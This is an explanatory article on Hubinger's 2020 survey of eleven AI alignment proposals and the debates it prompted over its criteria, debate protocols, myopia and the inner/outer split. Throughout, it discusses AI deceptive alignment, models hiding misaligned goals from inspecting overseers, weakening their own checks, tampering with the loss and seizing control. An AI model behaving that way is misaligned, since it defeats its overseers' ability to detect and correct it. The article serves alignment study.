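# Reception and influence of Hubinger's 2020 overview of eleven alignment proposals

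## What the 2020 overview contains

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. In May 2020, Evan Hubinger published *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical writing on alignment. A paper version followed in December. Hubinger was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and had earlier interned at OpenAI, where he worked on safety theory with Paul Christiano. Many of the proposals draw on Christiano's ideas.

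By 2020 researchers had proposed several schemes for training powerful AI safely, mostly in separate papers and posts. Hubinger complained that this literature dealt mainly with choosing a good objective to train on, and much less with whether the trained model would actually hold that objective. He also complained that it seldom compared the schemes directly. Each of the eleven proposals in the overview therefore combines a way of training a model with a way of guarding against hidden bad behaviour, and Hubinger assessed them all on the same four questions. Some of the combinations were new. For instance, DeepMind's paper on recursive reward modelling had mentioned feedback on a model's internal reasoning only as an option, and Hubinger built such oversight into the proposal.

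### The four criteria

Outer alignment is the question of whether we would like a model that truly tried to optimise whatever its training rewarded. A call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they finish has an outer alignment problem, because an employee who tries only to maximise that number will hang up on people.

Inner alignment is the question of whether training produces a model that is trying to achieve the training objective. By analogy, parents might pay a child for each book read, hoping the child will come to love reading. The child may instead learn to want the money, and would then read as much as a book lover until the payments stopped.

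The terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. That paper concerns trained models that themselves search through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on some internal objective. It defines outer alignment as closing the gap between what the programmers intend and what the training rewards, and inner alignment as closing the gap between what the training rewards and what the model internally pursues. In the paper's toy example, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward throughout training, so which goal the agent learned becomes clear only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

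The 2019 paper also describes deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it has other goals and expects good behaviour to serve them. Hubinger illustrated this on the podcast AXRP with a version of the maze story. A model wants to reach a green arrow, realises that training selects for reaching the exit, and heads for the exit until nobody can correct it. Much of the overview's material on inner alignment is about preventing or detecting deceptive alignment.

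The other two criteria come from a new division of competitiveness, which Hubinger called "a bit of a murky concept", into two parts. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training method without losing that lead. Similarly, a drug company six months ahead of its rivals could add one month of trials and stay ahead, but not three years. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system, if the method works, can do the jobs people want advanced AI for. A car limited to walking pace, for example, would be very safe but no use for commuting.

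Hubinger judged proposals on both alignment and competitiveness because it is easy to satisfy one by ignoring the other. Doing nothing, for example, causes no catastrophe directly, but it also doesn't change anyone else's plans. A useful proposal has to be safe and also give other developers a model to follow, help with later alignment research, or provide enough of an advantage to reduce the danger some other way. The criteria later drew objections, including over what it means to judge an objective by its theoretical optimum.

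### The building blocks and the list

The eleven proposals recombine a fairly small set of parts. The most common is amplification, in which a human answers questions with the current model's help, the model trains on the resulting answers or judgements, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. In the imitative version, the model learns to copy the assisted human's answers; in the approval-based version, it learns to produce answers the assisted human approves of. With unlimited data, model size and training time, imitative amplification approaches HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an idealised tree of humans who consult one another to answer a question. Hubinger regarded that limit as comparatively easy to reason about because it consists entirely of people. The approval-based limit contains models throughout, each optimising for approval.

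Recursive reward modelling trains an agent using a reward model, which learns from human feedback to score the agent's behaviour. It is recursive because the human giving the feedback can consult agents trained in earlier rounds. In debate, two copies of a model argue before a human judge. In microscope AI, developers train a model only to predict data, then study its internals to see what it has learned. Humans make the decisions, and the model itself does not act. STEM AI trains a system only on science, engineering and mathematics, in the hope that without a detailed understanding of people it will be much worse at deceiving them.

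The remaining parts are safeguards. Transparency tools are methods for inspecting what a model is computing internally. In intermittent oversight, a human uses these tools to inspect the model at intervals, with help from an earlier version of it. Relaxed adversarial training, a term from Christiano, makes the inspection part of training, so that the model learns to lower an overseer's estimate of the chance that it would behave catastrophically. Ordinary adversarial training has to find an actual input on which the model fails. Hubinger explained on AXRP that the relaxed form can instead use a description of a dangerous situation or a pattern of internal activity that would lead to failure, either of which may be much easier to find.

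These last two safeguards can each fail. Intermittent oversight may come only after a model has become deceptive and started hiding it. Relaxed adversarial training could steer a model away from deception from the start, but it could also produce a model that has merely learned to pass the check and whose internals are hard to understand. For both problems, Hubinger suggests looking for a simpler property that rules out deception. The main candidate is myopia, which means that a model chooses its output by a fixed local standard rather than by the output's later consequences.

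The full list, in Hubinger's order, is:

1. Reinforcement learning + transparency tools: train an agent by reward in a setting that favours honesty and cooperation, then inspect it before release.
2. Imitative amplification + intermittent oversight: the model copies the assisted human, who inspects it from time to time.
3. Imitative amplification + relaxed adversarial training: the same copying, but the model also trains directly on the overseer's verdict.
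4. Approval-based amplification + relaxed adversarial training: as in the third, with approval in place of copying.
5. Microscope AI: train a predictor, check that it does nothing but predict, and learn from its internals.
6. STEM AI: train on technical problems alone, and use transparency tools to check that the model thinks about nothing else.
7. Narrow reward modelling + transparency tools: learn a reward for one domain and have the agent halt when it meets something unfamiliar.
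8. Recursive reward modelling + relaxed adversarial training: extend the seventh to general tasks, with the model helping the human who gives feedback.
9. AI safety via debate with transparency tools: each debater may inspect the other's internals.
10. Amplification with an auxiliary reinforcement learning objective + relaxed adversarial training: the model also earns reward when the human it advises does well at some task.
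11. Amplification alongside reinforcement learning + relaxed adversarial training: train a question-answering model together with a separate agent, then discard the agent and release only the question-answerer.

Five of the eleven proposals have "amplification" in their names, and Hubinger treated recursive reward modelling as effectively another form of amplification. In a reply to a reader, Hubinger wrote that all eleven need at least some ability to interpret a model's internals for their inner alignment to work.

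### Debate with transparency tools, criterion by criterion

The ninth proposal, for example, builds on *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), in which two agents take turns making short statements and a human judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. Hubinger's version also lets a debater cross-examine earlier copies of its opponent and use transparency tools on them. The debater wins if it can use these tools to show the judge evidence of deceptive or catastrophic thinking.

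The overview credits cross-examination to an OpenAI team. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) describe debates between people over tricky physics questions, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. Dishonest debaters kept exploiting ambiguity, claiming to have meant whatever suited them at that point in the argument. The team's remedy was to question copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. A dishonest debater then has to either settle every detail in advance, which exposes the flaw in its argument, or give contradictory answers.

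Outer alignment in debate depends on whether honest, helpful advice is the strategy most likely to win. With enough training, the first debater will defend whichever position gives it the best chance of winning. If honesty wins, users can ask for the first debater's position and trust it. Hubinger called whether honesty wins a very open question. Some true positions may be harder to defend than false ones, perhaps because the arguments for them are more complicated, and the result will also vary with the questions, the judges and the length of the debate. Cross-examination might help honesty win.

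Inner alignment depends on the debaters using the transparency tools to check each other, and Hubinger saw two difficulties with this. One is that the second debater has to argue for an answer it does not believe, so any rule against deception must allow it to do so. Requiring myopia over a whole debate might work, though it could be hard to enforce. The other difficulty is the training signal. Debaters must learn how to inspect a model, that inspection wins debates, and what bad behaviour looks like. Providing examples of catching a deceptive model would seem to require deceptive models, which the developers are trying not to create.

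Results from similar methods are encouraging for debate's training competitiveness. In debate, a model plays a game against itself, and self-play had already produced very strong systems for Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft. But those games don't need a human to decide the winner. Relying on a human judge limits how much data developers can collect, so a model trained through debate would have to learn far more from each example. Training a second model to predict the judge's verdicts would ease the data shortage but introduce new safety problems.

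The case for debate's performance competitiveness rests on an analogy that Irving and colleagues had drawn with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve or check them. With optimal play, debate can settle any question in the class PSPACE (problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question) before a judge limited to polynomial time. Cross-examination raises this to NEXP, where the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long. Approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling can reach NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are quick to check. In theory, then, debate might be much more capable than either. Hubinger immediately qualified the point, writing that the theorem assumes arbitrarily strong debaters, which no real model will ever be, and that the practical difference between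 reaching NP and reaching NEXP "might be very minimal".

The caution held up well. Later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They illustrated this with RSA-2048, a very large number known to be the product of two primes that nobody had found. A dishonest debater picks a threshold and claims that the number has no prime factor below it and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but could only say which by making real progress towards finding the factors. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters' computing power is limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA (roughly, those with a short proof that a quick randomised check can verify), which is far below NEXP.

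Theorists have since made partial progress on the problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that mitigates it for arguments that do not depend on tiny errors in their parts. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees for the same class. For example, suppose a debater claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support a conclusion, when a majority do not. The debater must then have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, and an opponent who randomly checks one of the papers said to support the conclusion has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a lie. If the claim is instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the conclusion, a single error could overturn the result, and a debater who relies on such a fragile argument loses under the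 new rules. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do better on these problems while treating human judgement as a black box.

Experimental results are also mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

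### The limits Hubinger set

Hubinger opens the overview by asking readers to treat each entry as "my version of that approach" and not as one its inventors would endorse. He also limits the list to attempts to build advanced AI directly through machine learning. This excludes fundamentally different ways of making AI, other technologies that might give their owners a decisive advantage, and worldwide agreements not to build advanced AI. He notes in a footnote that he ordered the proposals for teaching purposes and did not rank them.

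Hubinger did not present the list as complete. A later edit mentions two newer proposals, imitative generalization and AI safety via market making. When a reader asked how many entries a full list would need, Hubinger replied that many of the additions would be new combinations of the same parts, such as recursive reward modelling with intermittent oversight, though other researchers would surely have their own versions. Critics later questioned the selection and grouping of proposals.

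Hubinger assessed each of the eleven proposals on four criteria, in words rather than scores. Most of his verdicts were conditional. For example, a proposal might be competitive if the valuable work turns out to be mostly thinking rather than fine motor control, or aligned if the overseer can spot deception early enough. A few verdicts were firmer. He thought microscope AI and STEM AI were both probably not outer aligned, though their safeguards might still keep them safe in practice. He also thought that inspecting a reinforcement learning agent only after training was unlikely to reveal deception. STEM AI was the only proposal that could not be used for alignment research, because its safety depends on its never thinking about people.

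## Objections to the four criteria and the replies

The first objections to the criteria appeared in the comments under the overview, where Hubinger answered many of them. Longer critiques followed as separate posts over the next two and a half years.

### One kind of competitiveness or two

One commenter on the overview doubted that training competitiveness and performance competitiveness are distinct criteria. The commenter's impression was that, for all eleven proposals, more training would always improve performance, however much a team had already spent. If so, a flaw that makes training more expensive and a flaw that makes the finished system worse have the same effect, because both lower the performance a team gets for its money. The distinction would make sense only if a system needed some fixed amount of training to perform well and gained little from more.

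One reply was that performance levels off in most training setups. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, improved quickly and then almost stopped, and further progress would have required a better algorithm. The rejoinder was that this holds for a single model but not for a family of similar ones, since GPT-3 presumably cost more to train than GPT-2 and also performed better. Another reply was that a team pays for training once, while poor performance affects every use of the system. The rejoinder was that if enough training could always fix poor performance, the only thing left to measure would be how steeply performance rises with spending.

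A single curve is enough in some cases but not in others. Suppose an ordinary method costs $100 million to train and 1 cent per answer to run, and three safer methods compete with it.

| Method | Training cost to match the ordinary method | Running cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $100 million | 1 cent |
| A | $300 million | 1 cent |
| B | levels off lower, so no budget is enough | 1 cent |
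| C | $100 million | 3 cents |

Method A illustrates the objection. A critic could call it expensive, or hold the budget at $100 million and call it weak, but both criticisms describe the same relationship between cost and performance. If the amount of training a team can afford doubles every year, a method that costs three times as much sets the team back about 19 months. A team could therefore use method A and stay ahead with a two-year lead, but not with a one-year lead.

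No lead is long enough with method B. Methods A and C can't be compared without an estimate of how much people will use the system. Each costs $400 million in total at 10 billion answers. At 1 billion answers, A costs $310 million and C costs $130 million, while at 100 billion, A costs $1.3 billion and C costs $3.1 billion.

AlphaZero is weak evidence that some methods have performance limits that more spending on training cannot raise, because a larger network might have raised its limit. The proposals themselves provide better evidence. If the tree of people in HCH cannot reproduce flashes of insight, no amount of imitative amplification will supply them. Similarly, more training in physics won't prepare STEM AI for work that depends on understanding people. The distinction between training competitiveness and performance competitiveness therefore holds despite the objection, mainly because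 some methods have such limits. Running costs are harder to classify, because a system that costs three times as much to run might be competitive for some jobs and not for others.

A different commenter doubted that any method relying on human feedback could compete with self-play like AlphaZero's. One respondent suggested dividing the work, so that people judge which outcomes are desirable and the system learns from experimental data which actions lead to them. The respondent conceded that people are used to judging both at once and would find it hard to separate the two, but added that a "real but expensive" solution would still be better than none. That seems right, since researchers could learn from such a solution even if nobody used it in a race.

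### Judging an objective by its optimum

Hubinger judged outer alignment by the model that does best on the training objective. Rohin Shah, who covered the overview in the Alignment Newsletter in June 2020, did not usually think of outer alignment this way. Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, and in the real world the surest way to minimise it is arguably to tamper with whatever computes it. This would apply to any loss function, so every objective, good or bad, would fail the criterion.

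One reply is to define the loss as a formula applied to the model's answers, independent of the physical computer that calculates it. Tampering with the computer then doesn't lower the loss. But someone still has to decide which questions the perfect model is asked and what counts as a perfect answer, and the longest dispute about outer alignment was about these decisions.

The dispute concerned models trained to predict. Hubinger assumed that a perfect predictor would do something like Bayesian inference on the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior. This idealised method starts from every computer program that could be generating the data. A program *n* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The predictor discards the programs that contradict the data so far and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

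Some short programs might simulate whole universes whose inhabitants have their own aims. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that if another universe is simpler than ours, the simplest way to predict a person here might be to run that universe and look up the person in a simulation its inhabitants have made. Those inhabitants would then control part of the prediction and have a reason to alter it. The argument is speculative. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a former sceptic gives it some credence but has many reservations.

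A commenter on the overview thought the problem of a malign universal prior should count as a failure of inner alignment. In the commenter's view, the developers would have been happy with the unbiased prediction they wanted, but they got something that acted like a predictor for a while and then pursued another goal. Hubinger replied that he meant outer alignment at the optimum. If the best possible prediction uses the universal prior, and that prior is malign, the objective itself is at fault.

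*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* (January 2021) agrees with the commenter. Imitating a person means predicting what they will do and then doing it, so if relying on prediction made microscope AI and STEM AI outer misaligned, it would do the same to imitative amplification. The post also points out that there are many universal priors, one for each choice of programming language, and that they make different predictions. Beings who manipulate a prediction to gain power have to make it less accurate, so they cannot control the prior that predicts best on all the data it is ever given. However, developers can't recognise that prior, because a malign predictor could do well throughout training and testing and sacrifice accuracy only later. This danger closely resembles deceptive alignment, which is an inner alignment problem.

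The post makes an exception for predictions that change what they predict. A system whose forecasts influence people might achieve the lowest loss by steering them towards a more predictable world, such as one with no people left.

Shah agreed that the malign prior is an inner alignment problem, but gave a simpler argument. Inference on the universal prior is a way of learning from limited data, and with unlimited data the malign programs lose their influence. He still disliked the definition of outer alignment, and tested it on an image classifier whose developers swap the labels for dogs and cats, or label people as gorillas. If this classifier still counts as outer aligned, he argued, the term seems meaningless. If it doesn't, neither does the original classifier, because somebody could always improve its categories. Hubinger replied that a badly labelled classifier would be aligned but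 less performance competitive.

They also discussed a case in which a particular text would drive GPT-3's researchers mad and make them hand GPT-3 control of the world. If optimal performance means the lowest total loss over all of history, the optimal model plausibly writes that text, takes over and feeds itself easy questions. If it means correctly predicting each word the model is given to predict, the optimal model never writes the text, because that would be a wrong prediction. The author preferred the second definition as closer to what training on examples rewards. Shah thought this might hold for the simplest kind of training, but said the safety came from myopia and doubted that it would extend to other objectives.

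The January 2021 post is right about the malign prior, and this removes one of Hubinger's reasons for judging that prediction-based proposals fail at outer alignment. His other reason still applies to STEM AI, which was that the best possible system for doing science would pursue computers, robots and laboratories strongly enough to come into conflict with people. Relabelling the problem also does not make it smaller because, as another commenter noted, inner alignment now has to include the whole problem of predicting well beyond the training data. The GPT-3 case supports Shah's wider complaint, since two reasonable definitions of optimal performance lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

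### A check nobody could specify

A commenter worried that intermittent oversight could fail in a cascade. The new model might realise that its goals differ from the human's and decide to hide this. When the human asks the older version to investigate, it might realise the same thing about its own goals and also decide to hide it.

Hubinger replied that a model which will turn deceptive once the idea occurs to it is already misaligned, so the overseer must catch it before it becomes deceptive. He accepted that this could be quite difficult and suggested verifying myopia, which should rule out deception. When another commenter asked whether a model trained with relaxed adversarial training might weaken the checks on itself, Hubinger again said that the real protection was verifying myopia.

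Much therefore depended on a test for myopia that did not exist. One commenter asked whether an algorithm could verify myopia or whether a person would have to judge it from the output of transparency tools. Hubinger hoped that myopia would be easier to verify than the absence of deception, but wrote that "we still really just don't know". Researchers lacked the tools, the understanding of what models compute and a good enough definition of myopia. Another commenter found the term "transparency tools" vague too, and pointed out that deciding what counts as a successful tool can go wrong in the same ways as specifying any other objective.

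In July 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, published an argument against training models myopically, citing the overview's second, third, fourth, tenth and eleventh proposals. In myopic training, as he used the term, a supervisor rewards each action immediately according to how much they approve of it, without waiting to see what follows. Ngo argued that this is a severe handicap because the supervisor must foresee consequences that ordinary training would reveal. DeepMind could train AlphaGo by checking who won, but the project might have taken years or decades longer if DeepMind had needed to understand the merits of every move in advance.

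Nor did Ngo think that myopic training makes a model safe. Let *M*(*s*, *a*) be the supervisor's approval of action *a* in situation *s*, let *s′* be the situation that follows, and let *γ* be the fraction by which an ordinary agent discounts rewards one step later. Then the reward

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *M*(*s*, *a*) − *γ* max*ₐ′* *M*(*s′*, *a′*)

gives a long-term planner the same best actions as the approval scores give a myopic agent. For instance, with *γ* = 0.9 and an approval of 10 both for the current action and for the best action after it, the reward is 10 − 9 = 1. The planner values the current action at 1 now plus 0.9 × 10 later, which is 10 again. Planning ahead can therefore help a model score well under either kind of training.

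Ngo's other main example was a model that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, a supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. If the model has planned to fill the book with propaganda for AI, the supervisor reads that propaganda while predicting the book and may come to approve of the plan. If the supervisor's predictions were too vague to contain the propaganda, they would also be too vague to guide a complicated task such as building a rocket.

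One commenter objected that the equivalence proves too much, since even random behaviour is optimal for some reward function, and this doesn't make it dangerous. Shah agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking, but argued that mistakes do less harm with approval than with reward. In a boat-racing experiment, for example, an agent drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race, and a person approving each action would have stopped it. Ngo answered that a supervisor who approves of whatever should lead to more berries will end up encouraging the agent to gather power too. Shah thought the supervisor would disapprove of the power-seeking. The two traced their disagreement to whether people can judge an action other than by estimating its results, which is easier to believe if the supervisor is more capable than the model.

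Hubinger said he cared much more about myopic thinking than about myopic training, and found it plausible that ordinary training could produce a myopic model. He also defended imitative amplification as a special case, because the overseer judges only how closely the model's actions match what the overseer would have done, not what those actions will lead to. Ngo called this a reasonable point but did not expect imitative amplification to be competitive.

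Ngo's argument weakens the hope that myopic training will reliably produce a myopic model, though it leaves open whether such a model would be safe. Joe Carlsmith makes the related point in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that training on short episodes can still make long-term goals more likely if the training aims to produce long-term planning. Developers would therefore have to verify myopia directly. Hubinger had already said that nobody knew how to do this, so a favourable verdict on inner alignment that relies on myopia depends on future research finding a way.

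### Grades for power and trust

One commenter found the four criteria incomplete and graded all eleven proposals on two more: whether the system would be powerful enough to take over the world, and whether the commenter would trust it "farther than I could throw it" in unfamiliar domains.

| Proposal | Power | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reinforcement learning + transparency tools | High | Very low |
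| 2. Imitative amplification + intermittent oversight | Medium | Low |
| 3. Imitative amplification + relaxed adversarial training | Medium | Medium-low |
| 4. Approval-based amplification + relaxed adversarial training | Medium | Low |
| 5. Microscope AI | Very low | High |
| 6. STEM AI | Low | Medium |
| 7. Narrow reward modelling + transparency tools | High | Medium |
| 8. Recursive reward modelling + relaxed adversarial training | High | Low |
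| 9. Debate with transparency tools | Medium-low | Low |
| 10. Amplification with an auxiliary reinforcement learning objective | Medium | Medium-low |
| 11. Amplification alongside reinforcement learning | Medium-low | Medium |

No proposal scores high on both, and the most trusted one, microscope AI, is also the least powerful. Narrow reward modelling comes out best overall. This puzzled another reader because the proposal lacks the repeated safety checks of the amplification proposals. The commenter answered that such recursion is more trouble than it's worth because it keeps selecting for whatever scores well, which will be bad in the limit. The commenter also admitted that narrow reward modelling still has large unsolved problems and that its vagueness left room for hope.

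The grades are one person's impressions, and most have little argument behind them. Adding trust in new domains as a criterion would mostly duplicate inner alignment, because a model's wrong goal may become apparent only when circumstances change. Power is a more useful additional criterion, because a performance-competitive system could still do little to stop a less careful developer.

A later commenter raised two questions that the outer/inner framework takes as settled. The first is whose values count, given that values differ between cultures and individuals. The second is how far an AI's values should change over time, since few people today would want to live under an AI aligned in the 1600s.

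### Doubts about the outer/inner split

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejected the division between inner and outer alignment in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). He criticized a plan in which developers find an objective that captures what people want, train the AI on it, and make the AI care only about that objective. Christiano had described such a two-step plan on AXRP, but warned that one generally cannot look at a system and say which part is outer alignment and which is inner.

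Turner first objects to making a judge's score the AI's objective. Suppose developers want diamonds and build an AI that cares only about getting a high score from a judge who estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. If any plan can fool the judge, the AI has a reason to look for it, and Turner was 95% confident that such plans would exist. The developers would then have to make the judge strong enough to withstand an adversary they had built. Turner would rather train the AI to care about diamonds directly.

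He also denied that the training objective has to resemble the goal. He compared the loss to a chisel that shapes the network, and a chisel need not look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs first gives it a treat for lifting its front paws. Lifting the paws is not the trainer's goal, but rewarding it helps the dog learn to stand.

Turner based his case against aiming for inner alignment on how human values form. The brain's reward system shapes what a person values, but people don't simply pursue its signals. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is an inner alignment failure by this standard, and an admirable one. Turner also cited a woman who could stimulate her brain at will through an electrode, and who neglected her family and her health to do so. If human values arise through inner alignment failures, he argued, then a programme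 that forbids such failures rules out the only process known to have produced human values. He guessed that this was about one bit of evidence against the inner/outer split, enough to double the odds against it.

Some readers accepted the chisel comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. If training shapes a model's values only indirectly, one wrote, then developers have even less control over the result, and alignment is harder. Another argued that training would still need a fairly robust objective, because a system that sometimes rewards the AI for cubic zirconia, or fails to notice a diamond the AI has hidden, will gradually push its values away from diamonds. Turner replied that the reward the AI actually receives in training matters, not the highest reward it could imagine. This weakens the case for requiring a perfect objective, but hidden and fake diamonds can turn up in ordinary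 training, so developers still need a reasonably good objective.

Others kept the division in a looser form. One reader had always treated it as a way to find flaws in a proposal, and was surprised that anyone took it for two problems to solve separately. A writer on brain-like AI called it an excellent starting point, but gave a case where the two halves conflict. An AI might learn, correctly, that hacking its own reward system would bring high reward, which would make it better aligned with its reward but also more dangerous. Another researcher agreed with Turner that a model need not pursue the training objective to be safe, and proposed requiring only that it behave well enough by that objective, including in situations it did not meet in training.

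Hubinger presented the four criteria as necessary for any plan to build safe advanced AI by current methods. Turner gives good reason to doubt this for outer and inner alignment. A model could have several values, none of them identical to its training objective, and still care enough about people to be safe. Hubinger had already allowed for safety without outer alignment in his verdicts on microscope AI and STEM AI. Failing either alignment criterion therefore shows a way a proposal could go wrong, which its safeguards would have to prevent, but does not by itself rule the proposal out.

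## The choice of proposals, compared with other surveys

Some readers accepted the four criteria but wondered why Hubinger had applied them to these eleven proposals. Shah sorted the proposals into a few types for the Alignment Newsletter. Seven combine a safeguard against hidden bad behaviour with a recursive technique for outer alignment, in which people supervise a model with a model's help. Two combine such a safeguard with a non-recursive technique, either ordinary reinforcement learning among several agents or a reward learned for one narrow domain. The other two are microscope AI and STEM AI.

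Shah was glad the overview existed. He wrote that a reader could have pieced together most of the proposals from other blog posts, but that no single article had given a full picture of even one of them.

### Missing combinations

The seven recursive proposals draw on six training methods and three safeguards, which could be paired in 18 ways. The numbers in the table give each proposal's place in Hubinger's list.

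| Training method | Transparency tools alone | Intermittent oversight | Relaxed adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | – | 2 | 3 |
| Approval-based amplification | – | – | 4 |
| Recursive reward modelling | – | – | 8 |
| Debate | 9 | – | – |
| Amplification with an auxiliary reinforcement learning objective | – | – | 10 |
| Amplification alongside reinforcement learning | – | – | 11 |

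More than half of the cells are empty. Hubinger gave one of them, recursive reward modelling with intermittent oversight, as an example of what a full list would include. He didn't think that covering such pairs separately would add much, and his analysis of the second and third proposals supports this view. Both use imitative amplification and approach HCH in the limit, so *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* treats their outer alignment and performance competitiveness as effectively the same, and only the other two criteria needed a new analysis.

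Five of the seven proposals use relaxed adversarial training, and only imitative amplification appears with two different safeguards. Because of these gaps, a reader who wants to know whether occasional inspection would be enough for recursive reward modelling still has to guess from the amplification case.

Ngo liked the overview but was a little confused by the selection, since the same parts could produce many more proposals. In July 2020 he tried to describe the whole space of possibilities. He began by writing four of the techniques as variants of one step. Each technique uses Amp(*M*), a human answering questions with access to a model *M*, to train the next version of the model.

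Suppose the task is to summarise a long book. In imitative amplification, Amp(*M*) writes a summary and the new model learns to copy it. In approval-based amplification, the new model writes the summary and Amp(*M*) rates it. In recursive reward modelling, Amp(*M*) supplies a reward function for summaries, and the new model learns to score well on it. In debate, the new model defends its summary against Amp(*M*).

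One reader thought Ngo had misdescribed debate, because the new model debates itself while Amp(*M*) judges. Ngo replied that the original version uses an unassisted human judge, but that he wanted to show what the four techniques have in common. If Amp(*M*) means the judge together with one of the debaters, then Amp(*M*) questions the new model's answer and rewards the model when no flaw turns up. The reader found this reasonable, but added that an unaided judge would limit what debate can do, so in practice developers would need something like imitative amplification to help the judge follow complex debates.

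Ngo then proposed six axes on which any proposal could be placed:

- **Supervised:** how much it relies on good supervision by a human, who may have a model's help.
- **Structured:** how much its safety depends on setting up a specific structure, such as a tree of agents with separate subtasks.
- **Adversarial:** how much AIs compete with each other during training.
- **Language-based:** how much it relies on interaction in natural language.
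- **Interpretability-dependent:** how much it relies on people's ability to understand a network's internals.
- **Environment-dependent:** how much it depends on the choice of training environment or data, leaving supervision aside.

Debate and STEM AI differ widely on most of these. Debate is strongly adversarial and heavily language-based, and it depends less on the training environment. It is fairly structured, though less so than recursive reward modelling, because each debate follows only one path through the tree of possible arguments. STEM AI is among the least adversarial proposals and makes little use of natural language. It doesn't need a human to recognise good actions or even good outcomes, but it depends heavily on its training data because the model is meant to stay ignorant of people.

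Hubinger had said that all eleven proposals need some ability to interpret a model. The interpretability axis adds to the overview by showing that they need very different amounts. Microscope AI requires a detailed understanding of how a network thinks, though in theory developers could do the analysis once. Adversarial training needs tools that run frequently during training and can generate examples of misbehaviour, which Ngo expected to be harder still.

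Ngo hoped the axes would also suggest new proposals. He was interested, for example, in an adversarial version of STEM AI, perhaps one that imitated the way human scientists work. He did not grade the proposals, because too little was known about how advanced AI would develop. He preferred to ask how much a proposal would help under certain assumptions, and separately how likely those assumptions were. If there are ten equally likely and equally dangerous scenarios, a method that halves the risk in only one of them lowers the overall risk by 5%, as much as a method that lowers it by 5% in all ten. Ngo thought such specialised methods would become more worthwhile as the field grew.

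Few people took up the scheme. Almost two years later, a reader who found it innovative was surprised that it had attracted only a few comments and one link from another post. The reader asked whether something had replaced it, and the closest thing they knew of was a later framework by Hubinger for evaluating proposals rather than classifying them. Ngo had warned that comparisons on the "structured" axis would always be very subjective.

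The overview was not much help with classification. In June 2020 someone asked online what the high-level approaches to alignment were, and Hubinger recommended his list. The questioner had reread it before asking, and replied that it did more to explain the individual proposals than to find ways of grouping them. That seems fair, since the proposals' names list their parts, but Hubinger left grouping them to Shah, Ngo and other readers.

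### Too many versions of one idea

Another worry was that the eleven proposals are too similar. Hubinger had told a reader that researchers still hadn't explored the full space of ways to align systems built by current methods, and that finding new approaches to add to the list was one of the most exciting open problems. The reader agreed, but had mixed feelings about how many approaches were converging on recursive supervision, which the reader counted in at least eight of the eleven. The convergence might be a sign that the idea is good, but it might also leave the field worse off than a more varied set of approaches would.

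To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose each of Shah's seven recursive proposals has a 20% chance of working. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁷, or about 79%. If they all depend on whether recursive supervision works, and so succeed or fail together, it is only 20%. The real degree of dependence is presumably somewhere in between, since the safeguards differ and could fail separately. The four non-recursive proposals spread the risk only partly, because they too need some way to interpret a model.

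The reader had no strong intuition about which very different directions might be promising, but suggested not giving up on modelling humans, a task that advances in neuroscience might make easier.

Another reader, who called the overview an all-time favourite post, wanted a new edition every year that added new proposals and deleted those that no longer seemed viable. The reader suggested that producing it could be somebody's paid job, and that people could point to the list and ask, "which one do you plan to use?" Hubinger had considered making the overview a living document, but wasn't willing to commit to regular updates. He thought he would be more willing to write a new version each year, especially with help. The list stayed at eleven, and in a later review of the post, the same reader still hoped for an official, regularly updated list.

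### What other surveys compare

Other people published surveys with different aims. The pseudonymous writer Larks reviewed the field every year from 2016 to 2021. In *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape*, Nanda (2021) explained why researchers do the work they do. In *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022) covered the field group by group. Arb Research published the third of its annual "shallow reviews" in 2025.

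| Survey | What it compares | How it judges | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Complete proposals | Four fixed criteria | People weighing up ways to build safe AI |
| Larks | Organisations | Research output against budget | Donors |
| Nanda | Motivations for research | Explanation, with some personal views | People who accept the problem and want to know what researchers do |
| Larsen and Lifland | Organisations, labs and projects | Each author's opinion | People who want to know who is doing what |
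| Arb Research | Research agendas | A standard template, with links to critiques | New researchers and people looking something up |

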